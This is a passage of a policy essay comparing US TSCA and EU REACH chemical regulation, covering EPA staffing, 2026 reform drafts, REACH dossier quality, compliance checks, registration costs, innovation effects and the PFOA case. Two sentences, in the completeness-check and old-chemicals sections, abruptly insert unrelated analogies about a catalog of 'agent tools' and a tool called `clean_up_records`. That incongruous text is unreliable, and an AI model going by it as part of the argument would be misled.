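Staffing matters much more. EPA's chemicals office had about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, when it estimated it needed 374. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to completing a review. EPA estimated the program had half the resources it needed. When EPA assigned a dedicated team of risk assessors to 79 waiting low-volume exemption requests, the team assessed all of them in two months.

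The effect of a staffing shortage, though, depends on the default. Before 2016, a shortage of reviewers let more chemicals through with little scrutiny, and companies hardly noticed, whereas now it keeps products off the market. Congress made EPA's capacity a limit on innovation when it required a finding, and EPA's appropriations for the program then stayed roughly level for six years.

Companies contribute to the delays too. EPA studied 94 reviews from 2019 to 2022 in which it had to redo its assessment because information was late or missing, sometimes more than once and with months of delay. In December 2024 it issued a procedural rule meant to reduce this rework.

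The best direct evidence of damage comes from GAO's 19 interviews. Sixteen manufacturers described delays, ten reported financial effects and four said that the process had harmed innovation. GAO chose its sample from companies that had filed notices, so it could not have heard from any that never filed. It did not check all of the companies' statements and warned that the results do not generalize. Six of the manufacturers said that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, which harms safety as well as business if the new chemical is less toxic. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals typically are less toxic, but EPA's assistant administrator agreed only that they are sometimes designed to replace riskier ones.

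So the required finding very probably delayed new products and discouraged some of them. Nobody has shown how many useful chemicals were lost. The fall in notices overstates the number, and it cannot be estimated from the interviews.

### The proposals of 2026

Both chambers of Congress considered loosening the review in 2026. In January, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill that would speed approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that EPA may raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The bill would give priority to new chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits and to those needed for national security or critical supply chains. It also covered testing powers and existing chemicals.

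The Senate environment committee followed in February with a draft on new chemicals. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that the draft would substantially change how EPA decides whether a company may make a new chemical, and would let EPA collect fees for another 20 years. In a summary quoted by IHMM, an institute for hazardous-materials managers, the committee called the current process "both uncertain and costly" and said it discourages companies from developing new chemicals. The American Chemistry Council adds that companies invest in plants that then stand idle, and that they move research to countries with more predictable reviews.

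Opponents reply that the drafts would weaken protection to fix a shortage of resources. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett, from the advocacy group PEER, rejects the claim that reviews kill innovation. She says that EPA had only 36 scientists for the work and that they sometimes receive little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. An environmental health group told GAO that the law's purpose is thorough evaluation, so speed is the wrong measure of EPA's performance.

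The evidence partly supports both sides. A product can wait more than a year for an answer, and companies have little control over the delay. But the record suggests that more reviewers and better notices would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* reports broad agreement that EPA needs adequate funding and that Congress should renew the fees in some form.

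Neither draft had been formally introduced by mid-2026, and Congress then postponed the amendments as the November elections approached. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended the fee authority only until December 11 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the fees could be renewed before then but larger changes to the act are unlikely. If the fee authority lapses, EPA will still have to make a finding on every new chemical but will have less money for the reviews.

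## REACH registration: "no data, no market", and what the files contained

Under TSCA, EPA's own scientists fill most of the gaps in the evidence on a new chemical. REACH gives that work to companies, for existing chemicals as well as new ones. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies from making a chemical in the EU or putting it on the market there until they have registered it. To register a chemical, a company sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which REACH set up.

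### What a company has to file

REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), requires companies to register a substance if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. The threshold applies to each manufacturer or importer separately, so ten companies could each import 900 kilograms of the same solvent without any of them having to register it. Above the threshold, companies must submit more data as the volume rises.

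| Tonnes a year, per company | What the dossier must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical and chemical properties, and a basic set of toxicity data |
| 10 or more | More toxicity data, and a report assessing the chemical's safety |
| 100 or more | The same, plus proposals for longer tests, such as tests for effects on reproduction |
| 1,000 or more | The same, plus proposals for the most demanding tests |

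Volume is only a rough guide to how many people come into contact with a chemical, but a company knows its own volume. The law can therefore require data before anyone has estimated exposure or found a sign of danger. EPA's test rules were so slow because the agency had to do one of these first.

Existing chemicals in the lowest band, from one to ten tonnes, are an exception. A company has to supply toxicity data on them only if they meet certain criteria that suggest possible danger. Otherwise it only has to describe their physical and chemical properties. This is close to the circular rule in TSCA, although ECHA published an inventory of chemicals likely to meet the criteria.

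The table also shows that a dossier for a high-volume chemical can be complete before anyone has run the longest tests, because the company only has to propose them at that stage.

The rules are lighter for intermediates, which are chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals. If the factory keeps an intermediate under strict control, the company generally files only the data it already has. *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts intermediates at about a third of EU chemical production. When ECHA began to verify companies' claims to qualify for the lighter rules in 2011, about 95% of the files it looked at contained no information on how the intermediate was used. By 2016, more than half of them contained enough.

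Companies that make the same chemical file its hazard data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the test results for the group, and each company adds its own identity and uses. They must share the costs fairly and transparently. A company may file separately if joining would cost too much, reveal trade secrets or commit it to data it disagrees with.

Under TSCA, a company that tested a substance voluntarily paid for the tests alone while its competitors went on selling the same substance. Joint filing under REACH removes this obstacle to testing, because competitors must also register and can use existing studies only with the owners' permission. This gives the owners some power over newcomers. By January 2017, companies had brought 61 data-sharing disputes to ECHA, a small number compared with the thousands of joint dossiers. In at least one dispute, the newcomer believed that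 the lead registrant was trying to keep it out of the market. Companies also complained to national authorities about the prices of data.

A company must register a new chemical before selling it in volumes above the threshold. For existing chemicals, the deadline depended on how much a company made or imported: 2010 for 1,000 tonnes or more, May 2013 for 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and May 2018 for 1 to 100 tonnes. By the first deadline, companies had submitted 27,418 complete dossiers on 5,346 substances. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reports that ECHA had received nearly 90,000 registrations by the last.

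An existing chemical could stay on sale without a dossier until its registration deadline. REACH therefore began as default-allow for most of the market, but it put the burden of proof on companies and fixed a date when the default would change, which TSCA's grandfathering did not.

### Waivers and read-across

A company can leave out a required test if it explains why the test is not needed. In a waiver, it might argue that the test is technically impossible, or that people have too little contact with the chemical for the result to matter. In read-across, it infers the chemical's hazards from those of a similar chemical. It must explain why the two should behave alike and include a sound study of the similar chemical.

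EPA's reviewers reason in the same way about new chemicals, but under REACH the company chooses the comparison, and it has a financial interest in the answer. REACH still encourages the practice because it tells companies to avoid tests on vertebrate animals whenever they can.

ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, drawn up with the Commission in 2019, says that companies filed substantially more waivers and substitutes for tests, and substantially fewer proposals for new tests, than lawmakers had expected 15 years earlier. It says this happened partly because lawmakers strengthened the provisions against animal testing while they were adopting REACH. Many of the waivers and substitutes lacked a solid scientific justification, and they took longer to assess than an ordinary test result. The Commission's review, as quoted by Romano (2018) in *No Data, No Market?*, concluded that the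 last-resort rule for animal tests had come "at the expense of hazard information".

### Two different checks

ECHA checks dossiers in two ways, and only the first determines whether a company may start selling.

In the completeness check, ECHA has three weeks to see whether the dossier contains every required element and whether the company has paid the fee. Under the regulation, this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. As in the old American review, the company may go ahead if the agency raises no objection in time, but here it must first submit a dossier. A catalog that treated agent tools this way would list `clean_up_records` as soon as the programmer had filled in the label, even if the label was false.

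Software did all of this checking until June 2016, when ECHA's staff began reading parts of some dossiers to catch irrelevant text and missing justifications. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 13,978 dossiers received that year, including updates, and staff checked 31% of them by hand. Even so, only about 1% of ECHA's decisions were negative (151, compared with 13,600 positive).

The compliance check comes later, if at all, and in it ECHA examines whether the data meet the law's requirements. ECHA drafts a decision that lists what is missing, and the company may comment. If a member state proposes an amendment, a committee of all the member states has to discuss it. The final decision gives the company a deadline, after which ECHA looks at the file again.

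The original law required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Lawmakers thought this and national penalties would be enough to make companies comply. In the 2019 plan, the Commission promised to propose a minimum of 20%. From 2009 to 2024, ECHA checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, according to the National Law Review (2025). For chemicals above 100 tonnes, the share was 34%.

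These totals count every registration a check covers, and one check of a joint dossier can cover many. In 2024, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations. In 2025 ECHA concluded 190 checks, slightly below its target of 200, and blamed staffing changes and computer problems.

REACH thus applies two standards of proof. To enter the market, a company has to show that it has the required kinds of evidence, or argue for omitting them. It has to prove the quality of its evidence only if ECHA selects its dossier.

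### How many files fall short

The best evidence on the average dossier comes from a project by the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, because it drew a random sample. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) examined eight kinds of information, called endpoints, in dossiers for chemicals registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. The endpoints included effects on reproduction, damage to genes and toxicity to wildlife.

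The researchers first screened 2,053 dossiers to see whether each endpoint had an accepted standard test, a proposal for one, or a good reason for having neither. This settled only about a third of the entries. On average, 12% of entries contained a standard test of the registered chemical itself, while 57% relied on a waiver or a substitute. They then randomly selected 500 dossiers and examined their waivers and substitutes.

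In those 500 dossiers, an average of 45% of the endpoint entries complied with the law and 24% did not. The researchers could not judge the remaining 31% without deeper scientific analysis. The share of failing entries could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 55%, even by the project's own criteria.

Those criteria were lenient in that the researchers mostly checked whether a waiver or read-across had the required form, and did not judge whether its science was right. They accepted 61% of the read-across arguments on this basis and rejected 17%.

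The results behind the averages also differ widely between endpoints. For toxicity to wildlife, 46% of the entries failed. For effects on reproduction, one of the most important hazards, only 9% failed, but another 76% remained unresolved, and the researchers could confirm just 14% as compliant. The joint action plan reports similar overall results for about 3,800 dossiers in the German work: a third met the requirements, a third probably did not, and a third were unclear.

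ECHA's own checks have found much higher failure rates. In 2016, 168 of 183 checks led to requests for more data. In 2018, 211 of 286 did, according to the Food Packaging Forum (2019). In a separate procedure called substance evaluation, national authorities examine chemicals that may pose a particular concern. Of 196 chemicals in that procedure, 126 lacked information the authorities needed.

Figures like these describe only the dossiers that ECHA checked, which it doesn't choose at random. About 85% of its 2016 evaluations concerned high-priority substances, and it concentrated on the information needed to identify chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes, harm reproduction or build up in the environment. Under the joint action plan, it also gives priority to chemicals whose data gaps keep it from judging whether they are a concern. Campaigners often cite the figures as if they described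 all dossiers. *Give bite to REACH*, a paper by the environmental law group ClientEarth, calls non-compliance "sky-high" because 93% of the dossiers that ECHA had checked lacked vital data.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of all dossiers look suspicious, and that 90% of those have a gap, compared with 40% of the rest. An agency that checks only the suspicious dossiers will report a failure rate of 90%, although the rate for all dossiers is 55%. The agency is right to check this way because its job is to find gaps, but its results cannot be used to estimate the rate for all dossiers.

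Targeting does not explain the whole difference, because the two figures count different things. The German project's 24% is a share of entries, whereas ECHA counts a whole dossier as deficient if it needs more data on anything. If each of eight entries had an independent 24% chance of failing, 89% of dossiers would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the dossiers of careless companies, which would make the share lower. In the German sample it is at least 46%, because that many dossiers failed on toxicity to wildlife alone.

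So at least 46% of the dossiers in a random sample had a definite gap, and the real share was probably much higher. ClientEarth's figure overstates how bad the average dossier was, but its complaint is broadly right. Some of the gaps were very basic. In 70% of the 152 evaluation decisions it adopted in 2016, ECHA asked the company to clarify what its substance was.

### What happens when a file fails

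Most companies supply the missing data once ECHA demands it, according to the joint action plan. Others miss the deadline, send a new waiver that is no better than the old one, or run a test that does not meet the conditions.

The law does not let ECHA revoke a company's registration for ignoring a final decision from a compliance check, according to an ECHA paper summarized in Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*. ECHA can only inform the national authorities, which decide whether to fine the company or stop its sales. It referred 33 cases to them in 2016. ECHA can revoke a registration for some other reasons, for example because a dossier is incomplete or the company no longer exists, and it made 206 decisions to revoke or invalidate registrations in 2025.

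One such dispute, described in the legal database lagen.nu, reached the EU's General Court. ECHA told a company in December 2017 that its dossier did not comply. In June 2020, ECHA found that the dossier still did not comply and informed the Italian authorities, which could then consider what to do.

The burden of proof therefore shifts back to the authorities. Formally, the company has to show throughout that its chemical is safe to use, but once it has a registration number, ECHA has to select the dossier, find the gap, get the member states to agree and defend its decision if the company appeals. The chemical normally stays on sale in the meantime. If the authorities do nothing, the evidence stays missing and the company loses nothing. ECHA concluded in 2016 that the transfer of the burden to industry "is not completed".

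The authorities' burden is still much lighter than EPA's under TSCA. ECHA has to show only that a dossier lacks something the law requires. It does not have to show that the chemical is dangerous, weigh the costs of a restriction or study substitutes.

A company also has little financial reason to file good data at the start. Suppose a test costs *c*, a written argument for skipping it costs *w*, and *q* is the chance that ECHA will check the dossier, reject the argument and demand the test. Filing the argument costs *w* + *qc* on average, so it is cheaper than testing at once whenever *w* is less than (1 − *q*)*c*. If the test costs €100,000 and *q* is 5%, a weak argument saves money as long as it costs less than €95,000 to write. Raising *q* to 20% lowers that limit only to €80,000.

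A penalty for failing the check would change the result far more than increasing the number of checks. If the argument costs €10,000 and *q* is 20%, a penalty above €350,000 makes it cheaper to run the test at once. Losing the right to sell a chemical could easily cost a company that much, so the lack of a power to revoke that right matters more than the number of checks. The calculation leaves out companies' honesty, their customers' demands and the many waivers that are sound. It also leaves out the risk of a bad test result, which makes skipping the test even more attractive.

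Companies have been slow to update their dossiers for much the same reason. REACH requires them to add new information on their own initiative, but about 64% of the registrations submitted since 2008 had never been updated by May 2016. Only a quarter of the companies in an ECHA survey routinely reviewed their data. But reminders helped, and after ECHA wrote to the registrants of 270 selected substances in 2016, they updated 40% of the dossiers within four months.

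### What data exist now

Despite their faults, the dossiers contain much information that authorities did not have before 2007. At the end of 2018, ECHA held 66,000 full dossiers on 16,500 substances, excluding those registered only as intermediates. By comparison, EPA's test rules and consent agreements had covered fewer than 250 existing chemicals by 2005. The two numbers measure different things, since a test rule produces new tests and a dossier may contain only old results and arguments. But many of those old results had previously been available only in company files.

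A study for the Commission tried to measure the improvement directly by following 237 chemicals, starting from the situation before REACH. Its ten-year update found that the available data were clearly better than in 2007 for workers, consumers and the environment. Of the 94 chemicals it examined in detail, 76 had a report assessing their safety, and the law did not require one for the other 18. This is good evidence that more usable information exists, but a dossier can improve a lot and still fall short of what the law requires.

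Registration also led companies to adopt stricter classifications for more than 700 substances that can cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. The Commission's review attributes these changes more to a better understanding of ingredients and impurities than to new tests, so having to record what was in a product revealed some of the dangers.

Authorities can also use the dossiers to decide which substances to examine next. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes, or had moved into that range, and identified 18 that might need an official hazard classification or a restriction. EPA could not have done this for the many high-volume chemicals on which it found no basic data in 1998.

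Registration still leaves large gaps in the data. Chemicals below one tonne need no registration, and many existing chemicals between one and ten tonnes need no toxicity data. For polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, companies register only the building blocks. Poor dossiers have also delayed other parts of REACH, because authorities cannot easily identify the chemicals that most need restricting when data are missing.

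### The shelved revision

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, partly to enforce "no data, no market" more strictly. Its proposals included letting registrations expire after ten years and allowing ECHA to revoke a company's registration if its dossier did not comply.

Both ideas would have put more of the burden back on companies. At present a poor registration lasts until an authority acts against it, whereas a registration with an expiry date would end unless the company renewed it. But this would have improved the data only if ECHA examined their quality at renewal. If ECHA only repeated the completeness check, companies could have filed the same weak arguments every ten years.

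Environmental groups and the chemical industry both supported the power to revoke. The EEB (2025), a network of environmental groups, welcomed it along with the time limit, and called for zero tolerance of non-compliant dossiers already on the market. Cefic, the chemical industry's European association, had already supported revocation in *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021), provided the conditions were clear and the legal process sound, because it would protect companies that obey the law from competitors that do not.

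The wider revision was more controversial. In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the analysis behind new proposals, rejected a first draft. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose one. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), her reason was that companies needed legal certainty and predictability, and she did not think it appropriate to reopen the law. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that industry groups, including Cefic, supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

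The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without a vote on a new law, and could use them to require more data on chemicals made in small volumes. Roswall also mentioned new work on enforcement but gave no details. ECHA's five-year report on REACH, published in June and summarized in Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), still listed data quality and late updates to registrations among the main problems.

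## What REACH cost and what testing rules did to new products

Even an incomplete dossier cost a company money, whether or not anyone suspected its chemical of being harmful. Before lawmakers adopted REACH, industry predicted that it would cost far more than the Commission said and would discourage new products. The EU already had some evidence about the effect on new products, because from 1981 to 2008 it required tests of new chemicals but largely exempted old ones.

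### Forecasts and actual costs

The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) put the direct cost of REACH at €2.3 billion over 11 years, or €2.6 billion in 2011 prices. The Commission had just softened its draft by requiring fewer tests, simplifying registration for small volumes and leaving out polymers, and it said such changes had cut the forecast by more than €10 billion. Reuters reported that industry still accused the Commission of underplaying the impact, especially on smaller firms.

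The table compares the 2003 forecast, in 2011 prices, with later figures. The later figures for the first two deadlines come from company surveys, and those for 2018 are estimates consultants made before that deadline.

| Registration deadline | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion |
| 2013 | about €580 million | €459 million |
| 2018, chemicals at 10 to 100 tonnes | €581 million | up to €1,136 million |
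| 2018, chemicals at 1 to 10 tonnes | €295 million | €228 million |

The overrun is smaller than it appears in the first row, because the €2.1 billion includes money that companies paid each other for existing test results, which is a cost to the buyer but income to the seller. Without these payments, the first two deadlines cost about €2.3 billion, roughly a third more than the €1.7 billion the Commission had forecast. The forecast figure also appears in the Commission's 2018 conclusions, as reproduced by EU Monitor.

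None of these figures is precise. The survey behind the 2010 figure gave a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and only 86 companies supplied the costs behind the 2013 figure. The consultancy Technopolis estimated a much higher total in 2016, about €650 million a year from 2004 to 2014, but it had figures from only 31 companies. Even this higher estimate was less than 0.2% of the industry's turnover.

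Industry's forecast was much further off. *Industry predicted the costs of REACH they were wrong*, by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, puts the total cost of registration at €3 billion, about €22 billion less than Cefic had predicted. Cefic's forecast may have been for the stricter draft, but on the Commission's figures that would explain only about half of the gap.

### What the money paid for

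In the 2003 forecast, testing made up €1.25 billion, more than half of the total cost. Its share was much lower in 2013, when companies spent €101 million of the €459 million on tests and other information, according to the European Commission's 2018 review. They spent €109 million on safety data sheets, which tell a chemical's users how to handle it. The remaining €248 million went to registration itself, including agency fees, letters of access, consultants and the companies' own staff. A company buys a letter of access from the lead registrant or the group that owns the data, which gives it the right to rely on the test results in a joint dossier.

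Companies preferred waivers and substitutes to new tests, so they did far less testing than the Commission had expected. The Commission had forecast 2,135 animal studies of effects on reproduction, for example. By March 2016 companies had submitted 73 and proposed another 183, although the deadlines for the large-volume chemicals that need these studies had already passed.

REACH therefore cost more than forecast and produced less new evidence. One reason is that lawmakers made joint filing compulsory after the forecast, so competing companies had to organize themselves into groups, negotiate prices and manage the shared dossier. A forecast based only on the price of tests would leave out these costs. Companies also used computer predictions less than the Commission had assumed and bought more old studies, which made up about half of the data collected for the first deadline.

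The European Commission's *General Report on REACH* (2013) found that most registrations cost a company €25,000 to €250,000, and typically €50,000 to €100,000. A complicated dossier could cost more than €1 million. Agency fees often made up half or more of the total cost for simple chemicals and small firms, but only 14% for chemicals registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes in 2013.

### Why small producers pay more per tonne

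Most of these costs do not depend on how much a company sells. According to the 2013 review, letters of access often accounted for more than half the cost of a registration and usually had a fixed price, whatever the buyer's volume.

Suppose two companies make the same solvent, one 20 tonnes a year and the other 2,000, and each pays an invented price of €40,000 for a letter of access. The agency fees below are the original ones for joint filing, listed in *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation* (Ghisetti and Quatraro, 2015). The last row spreads the total over ten years of production.

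| | Small producer | Large producer |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes a year | 20 | 2,000 |
| Letter of access | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Agency fee | €3,225 | €23,250 |
| Total | €43,225 | €63,250 |
| Cost per tonne | €216 | €3 |

If the solvent sells for €2,000 a tonne, registration takes almost 11% of the small producer's revenue from it and less than 0.2% of the large producer's. In practice, the large producer would pay more for its letter because REACH requires more data at higher volumes. But even if the letter cost €200,000, the large producer would pay only about €11 a tonne.

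The example also shows why discounts on agency fees, the EU's most direct help for small firms, can do so little to lower their costs. If ECHA charged the small producer nothing, the producer's cost would fall by only €16 a tonne. Tying the price of a letter of access to volume would help much more. The 2013 review mentioned this option, but the Commission's 2016 rule focused on making data owners itemize their costs.

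In 2013, small firms paid only 5% to 25% more per registration than large firms did, depending on the tonnage band, but they had to spread the cost over far fewer sales. They also needed the equivalent of half to one full-time employee for REACH work, which is 5% to 10% of the workforce in a firm with ten employees. Larger firms typically had REACH units of one to five people.

The 2013 review found that sellers of letters of access rarely explained how they set the price. Some small firms suspected that large firms used the price to push small ones out of the market, but the review did not establish this. It concluded that REACH had reduced the number of suppliers and concentrated the market.

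### Chemicals that left the market

About a quarter of the manufacturers and importers surveyed for the 2013 review said they had withdrawn at least one chemical, usually a small part of their range. By far the most common reason was that registration would make the chemical unprofitable. In the later survey, 32% of the companies that mix chemicals into products such as paints had lost a chemical from a supplier, compared with 5% of end users. The withdrawn chemicals were mainly specialties that companies made in small amounts and at low margins, as expected from the cost per tonne.

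These figures are shares of companies, not counts of chemicals, and they probably overstate what REACH removed. When one supplier stopped selling a chemical, its customers could usually buy it from another. Several trade associations said that the chemicals that disappeared completely had been near the end of their commercial life and would have gone anyway. Companies drop products every year, and nobody can say how many withdrawals REACH caused without knowing how many would have happened under the old rules. The survey may also have missed some of REACH's effects, since a small supplier that closed because of it would not have responded.

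It is also hard to say how many of the withdrawals were a loss. Some companies dropped a chemical partly because of its hazards, which the law was meant to encourage. Others dropped chemicals that may have been harmless but did not earn enough to pay for a dossier. Default-deny removes both kinds of product, and outsiders cannot tell them apart because the company files no data in either case.

Some companies close to a volume threshold also cut production to stay below it. The Commission heard that foreign companies could avoid the earliest deadline by setting up several EU subsidiaries, each importing less than 1,000 tonnes. For a small, slow-growing firm, crossing a threshold by one tonne can bring costs that its extra sales will not cover for years.

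### How the old rules protected old chemicals

Before REACH, the EU treated chemicals differently according to when they had reached the market. About 100,000 chemicals that companies had declared to be on sale in September 1981 counted as "existing". A company that introduced any other chemical had to test it before selling even 10 kilograms of it a year. According to a European Parliament summary, companies had brought only 3,000 new chemicals to market under these rules, and existing ones still made up more than 99% of the total volume.

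For example, if the tests on a new solvent cost €20,000 and its maker expects to sell 100 kilograms in the first year, the tests add €200 to the cost of each kilogram. The maker of an existing solvent has no such cost. Customers would have to value the new solvent at €200 a kilogram more than the old one, at least at first, even if the new one was less toxic. Most new products start with small sales, so the low threshold made testing most expensive per kilogram when a product had the fewest buyers.

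The rules could also make a new product look more dangerous to customers than an old one. A test might show that the new solvent irritated the skin, while the old one had no known hazards because nobody had tested it. If a catalog required tests only for agent tools listed after today, the developer of a safer replacement for `clean_up_records` would face the same disadvantage.

According to the Parliament's summary, the system encouraged the continued use of untested chemicals and inhibited research and innovation. The Commission gave the same reasons for reform in *REACH in brief* (2007). Both institutions were making the case for a new law, and neither could observe the chemicals that companies never developed. But the incentive was strong, and companies partly confirmed it in a 2011 survey for the Commission. Nearly half of the 500 companies surveyed said that unequal testing requirements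 had been a problem, and a third said that REACH had effectively addressed it.

REACH narrowed the gap between the rules for old and new chemicals. It required dossiers for old chemicals and, as the environmental policy institute IEEP (2023) notes, raised the threshold for new ones from 10 kilograms to one tonne. Some of the gap remained because old chemicals had later deadlines and, in the lowest volume band, lighter data requirements.

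### New products after REACH

ECHA saw no sign that REACH had reduced the flow of new chemicals. The 2018 review counted 1,745 since 2008, or about 195 a year, with a steady upward trend. The 3,000 under the old rules amount to about 140 a year, if that count runs from 1981 to the Commission's proposal of 2003. ECHA warned, however, that the two series are hard to compare. The old count included chemicals sold in amounts as small as 10 kilograms, whereas the new one starts at a tonne and so misses many small products. That makes the increase more impressive, though growth in the world market or advances in chemistry may explain part of it.

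In the US, by contrast, companies filed fewer notices after Congress tightened the review of new chemicals in 2016. The EU eased the rules for new chemicals and tightened them for old ones at the same time, so its experience cannot isolate the effect of stricter testing on new products.

Companies gave a gloomier account in surveys. The largest survey study, RPA's 2015 *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs*, supplied most of the figures in the 2018 review. Its methods included 1,200 telephone interviews, an online survey and in-depth interviews with 56 firms. In the study, 35% of companies said REACH had harmed their capacity to innovate and 11% said it had helped. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, at least temporarily. About 35% said REACH had lengthened their time to market, by six months or more in 15% of cases.

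These answers are good evidence of how companies assigned their staff, which they can observe directly. They are weaker evidence about innovation as a whole, because managers have to guess what their company would have invented without REACH and may stand to gain from a lighter law. But in the same survey, about a quarter of companies reported doing more research because of REACH, and 23% said they had launched new products or services using what they learned from complying.

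Patent counts provide evidence that does not rely on companies' opinions. Ghisetti and Quatraro counted applications by 288 companies in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered chemicals for use in food. On average, these companies applied for fewer patents from 2008 to 2011 than in the four years before. But European patenting in chemicals had been falling since 2000, and once Ghisetti and Quatraro removed this trend, the difference was no longer statistically significant for chemical patents, environmental patents or patents in general.

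So the study found neither the harm industry predicted nor the boost the Commission promised. It could easily have missed a moderate effect of either kind. REACH applied to every company, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and the later years included the financial crisis. Some companies may have changed their research before 2007, while lawmakers were still debating the regulation. The data also end before the 2013 deadline, when less familiar chemicals began to need dossiers.

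The industry's overall performance is an even worse guide. The EU's share of world chemical sales fell from 32% in 1999 to 21% in 2010, but the decline began well before REACH, and China's industry was growing fast. European producers also pay more for energy and raw materials than American and Middle Eastern ones do, and chemicals is the most energy-intensive branch of EU manufacturing. A 2016 study for the Commission used a model to estimate that registration costs had reduced EU chemical exports by 0.01%, but the Commission drew no firm conclusion from it.

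### What companies looked for

Before REACH was law, industry relied on a study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee* reports that the consultancy expected delays in reaching the market and compulsory disclosure to weaken innovation. It rejected the idea that strict rules would give European companies a lead, because their foreign competitors would not have to follow them. The study did not cover benefits to health or the environment.

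The argument about foreign competitors has held up fairly well, since only 3% of companies in the 2015 survey said REACH had helped them open markets outside the EU. But putting a new chemical on the market was not always cheaper elsewhere. The cost under REACH was in the middle of the range for the EU, the US, Canada, Japan, China and South Korea.

Industry was also right that compliance would take resources from research. More than 60% of companies in the 2011 survey said it had, although nearly half of those had increased their total research spending to compensate.

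The prediction looks weakest on the direction of research. In the 2011 survey, 40% of chemical companies reported a shift toward health, safety and environmental protection that would not otherwise have happened. In the 2015 survey, over half of the companies that had lost a chemical did research to find an alternative. When authorities put a substance on the candidate list, which names substances of very high concern that may later need authorization, 30% of the affected companies began looking for a different formulation and 9% for a new substance.

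Companies redirected much of this research because a particular chemical was under threat, not because they had a general duty to file a dossier. The case that restrictions push companies toward substitutes is therefore stronger than the case that registration does. Registration may still help them choose good substitutes. In a separate survey, 85% of companies said that substitution was hindered by missing information on the hazards of alternatives and by uncertainty about how the law would treat them. A company that replaces a listed solvent with an untested one may see the replacement listed a few years later.

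A manager can reasonably regard such research as a cost, because it replaces a product that already sold well. Its value to everyone else depends on how dangerous the old product was, and counts of patents and registrations do not measure that danger.

### The chemicals omnibus

In July 2025 the Commission proposed the chemicals omnibus, a package of simplifications that it expected to save industry at least €363 million a year. The package amends three regulations, which cover cosmetics, fertilising products, and the classification and labelling of hazardous chemicals (Europalov, *Forenkling av visse krav og prosedyrer for kjemiske produkter (Omnibus VI)*, 2025). Dobler reported in *Chemikalien-Omnibus* on November 20, 2026 that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had given its final approval. Companies will have 15 months instead of six to introduce new labels.

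The omnibus does not amend REACH itself, but it replaces the special information requirements for ingredients in fertilising products with the standard REACH ones. Other chemicals still need the same dossiers as before, at the same volumes. The €363 million is a forecast of yearly savings under all three regulations, so it cannot be subtracted from the cost of registration.

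## Exposure and harm under the two laws

The cost of REACH is known at least roughly. It is much harder to say whether the law made anyone healthier, partly because arguments about chemicals law tend to treat four things as one: the data companies file, the restrictions authorities adopt, the amount of a chemical in people's bodies, and the illness or damage that results. Any of these can change without the others. For example, authorities may restrict a chemical that manufacturers have already abandoned.

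Scientists measure how much of a chemical is in people's bodies through biomonitoring, or testing blood or urine for the chemical or its breakdown products. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has regularly tested a sample of the whole population since 1999. European researchers rely on national programs and, more recently, on joint projects.

### PFOA

Manufacturers used PFOA to make Teflon and other non-stick materials. It belongs to the PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong.

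DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 1961 its toxicologists had seen enlarged livers in exposed animals. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported eye defects in the young of exposed rats, DuPont tested pregnant workers and found that at least one had passed PFOA to her fetus. In 1984 it found the chemical in local tap water.

EPA learned most of this in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company records while suing DuPont on behalf of a cattle farmer. In 2004 EPA alleged that DuPont had withheld the results on pregnancy and drinking water, violating TSCA's requirement to report substantial risks. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

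So for two decades EPA lacked data that already existed, and it would not have needed a test rule to get them. Requiring companies to file a dossier might have helped, because EPA could more easily notice a blank under "effects on reproduction" than a report that never arrived. But a company willing to withhold a result could also leave it out of a dossier.

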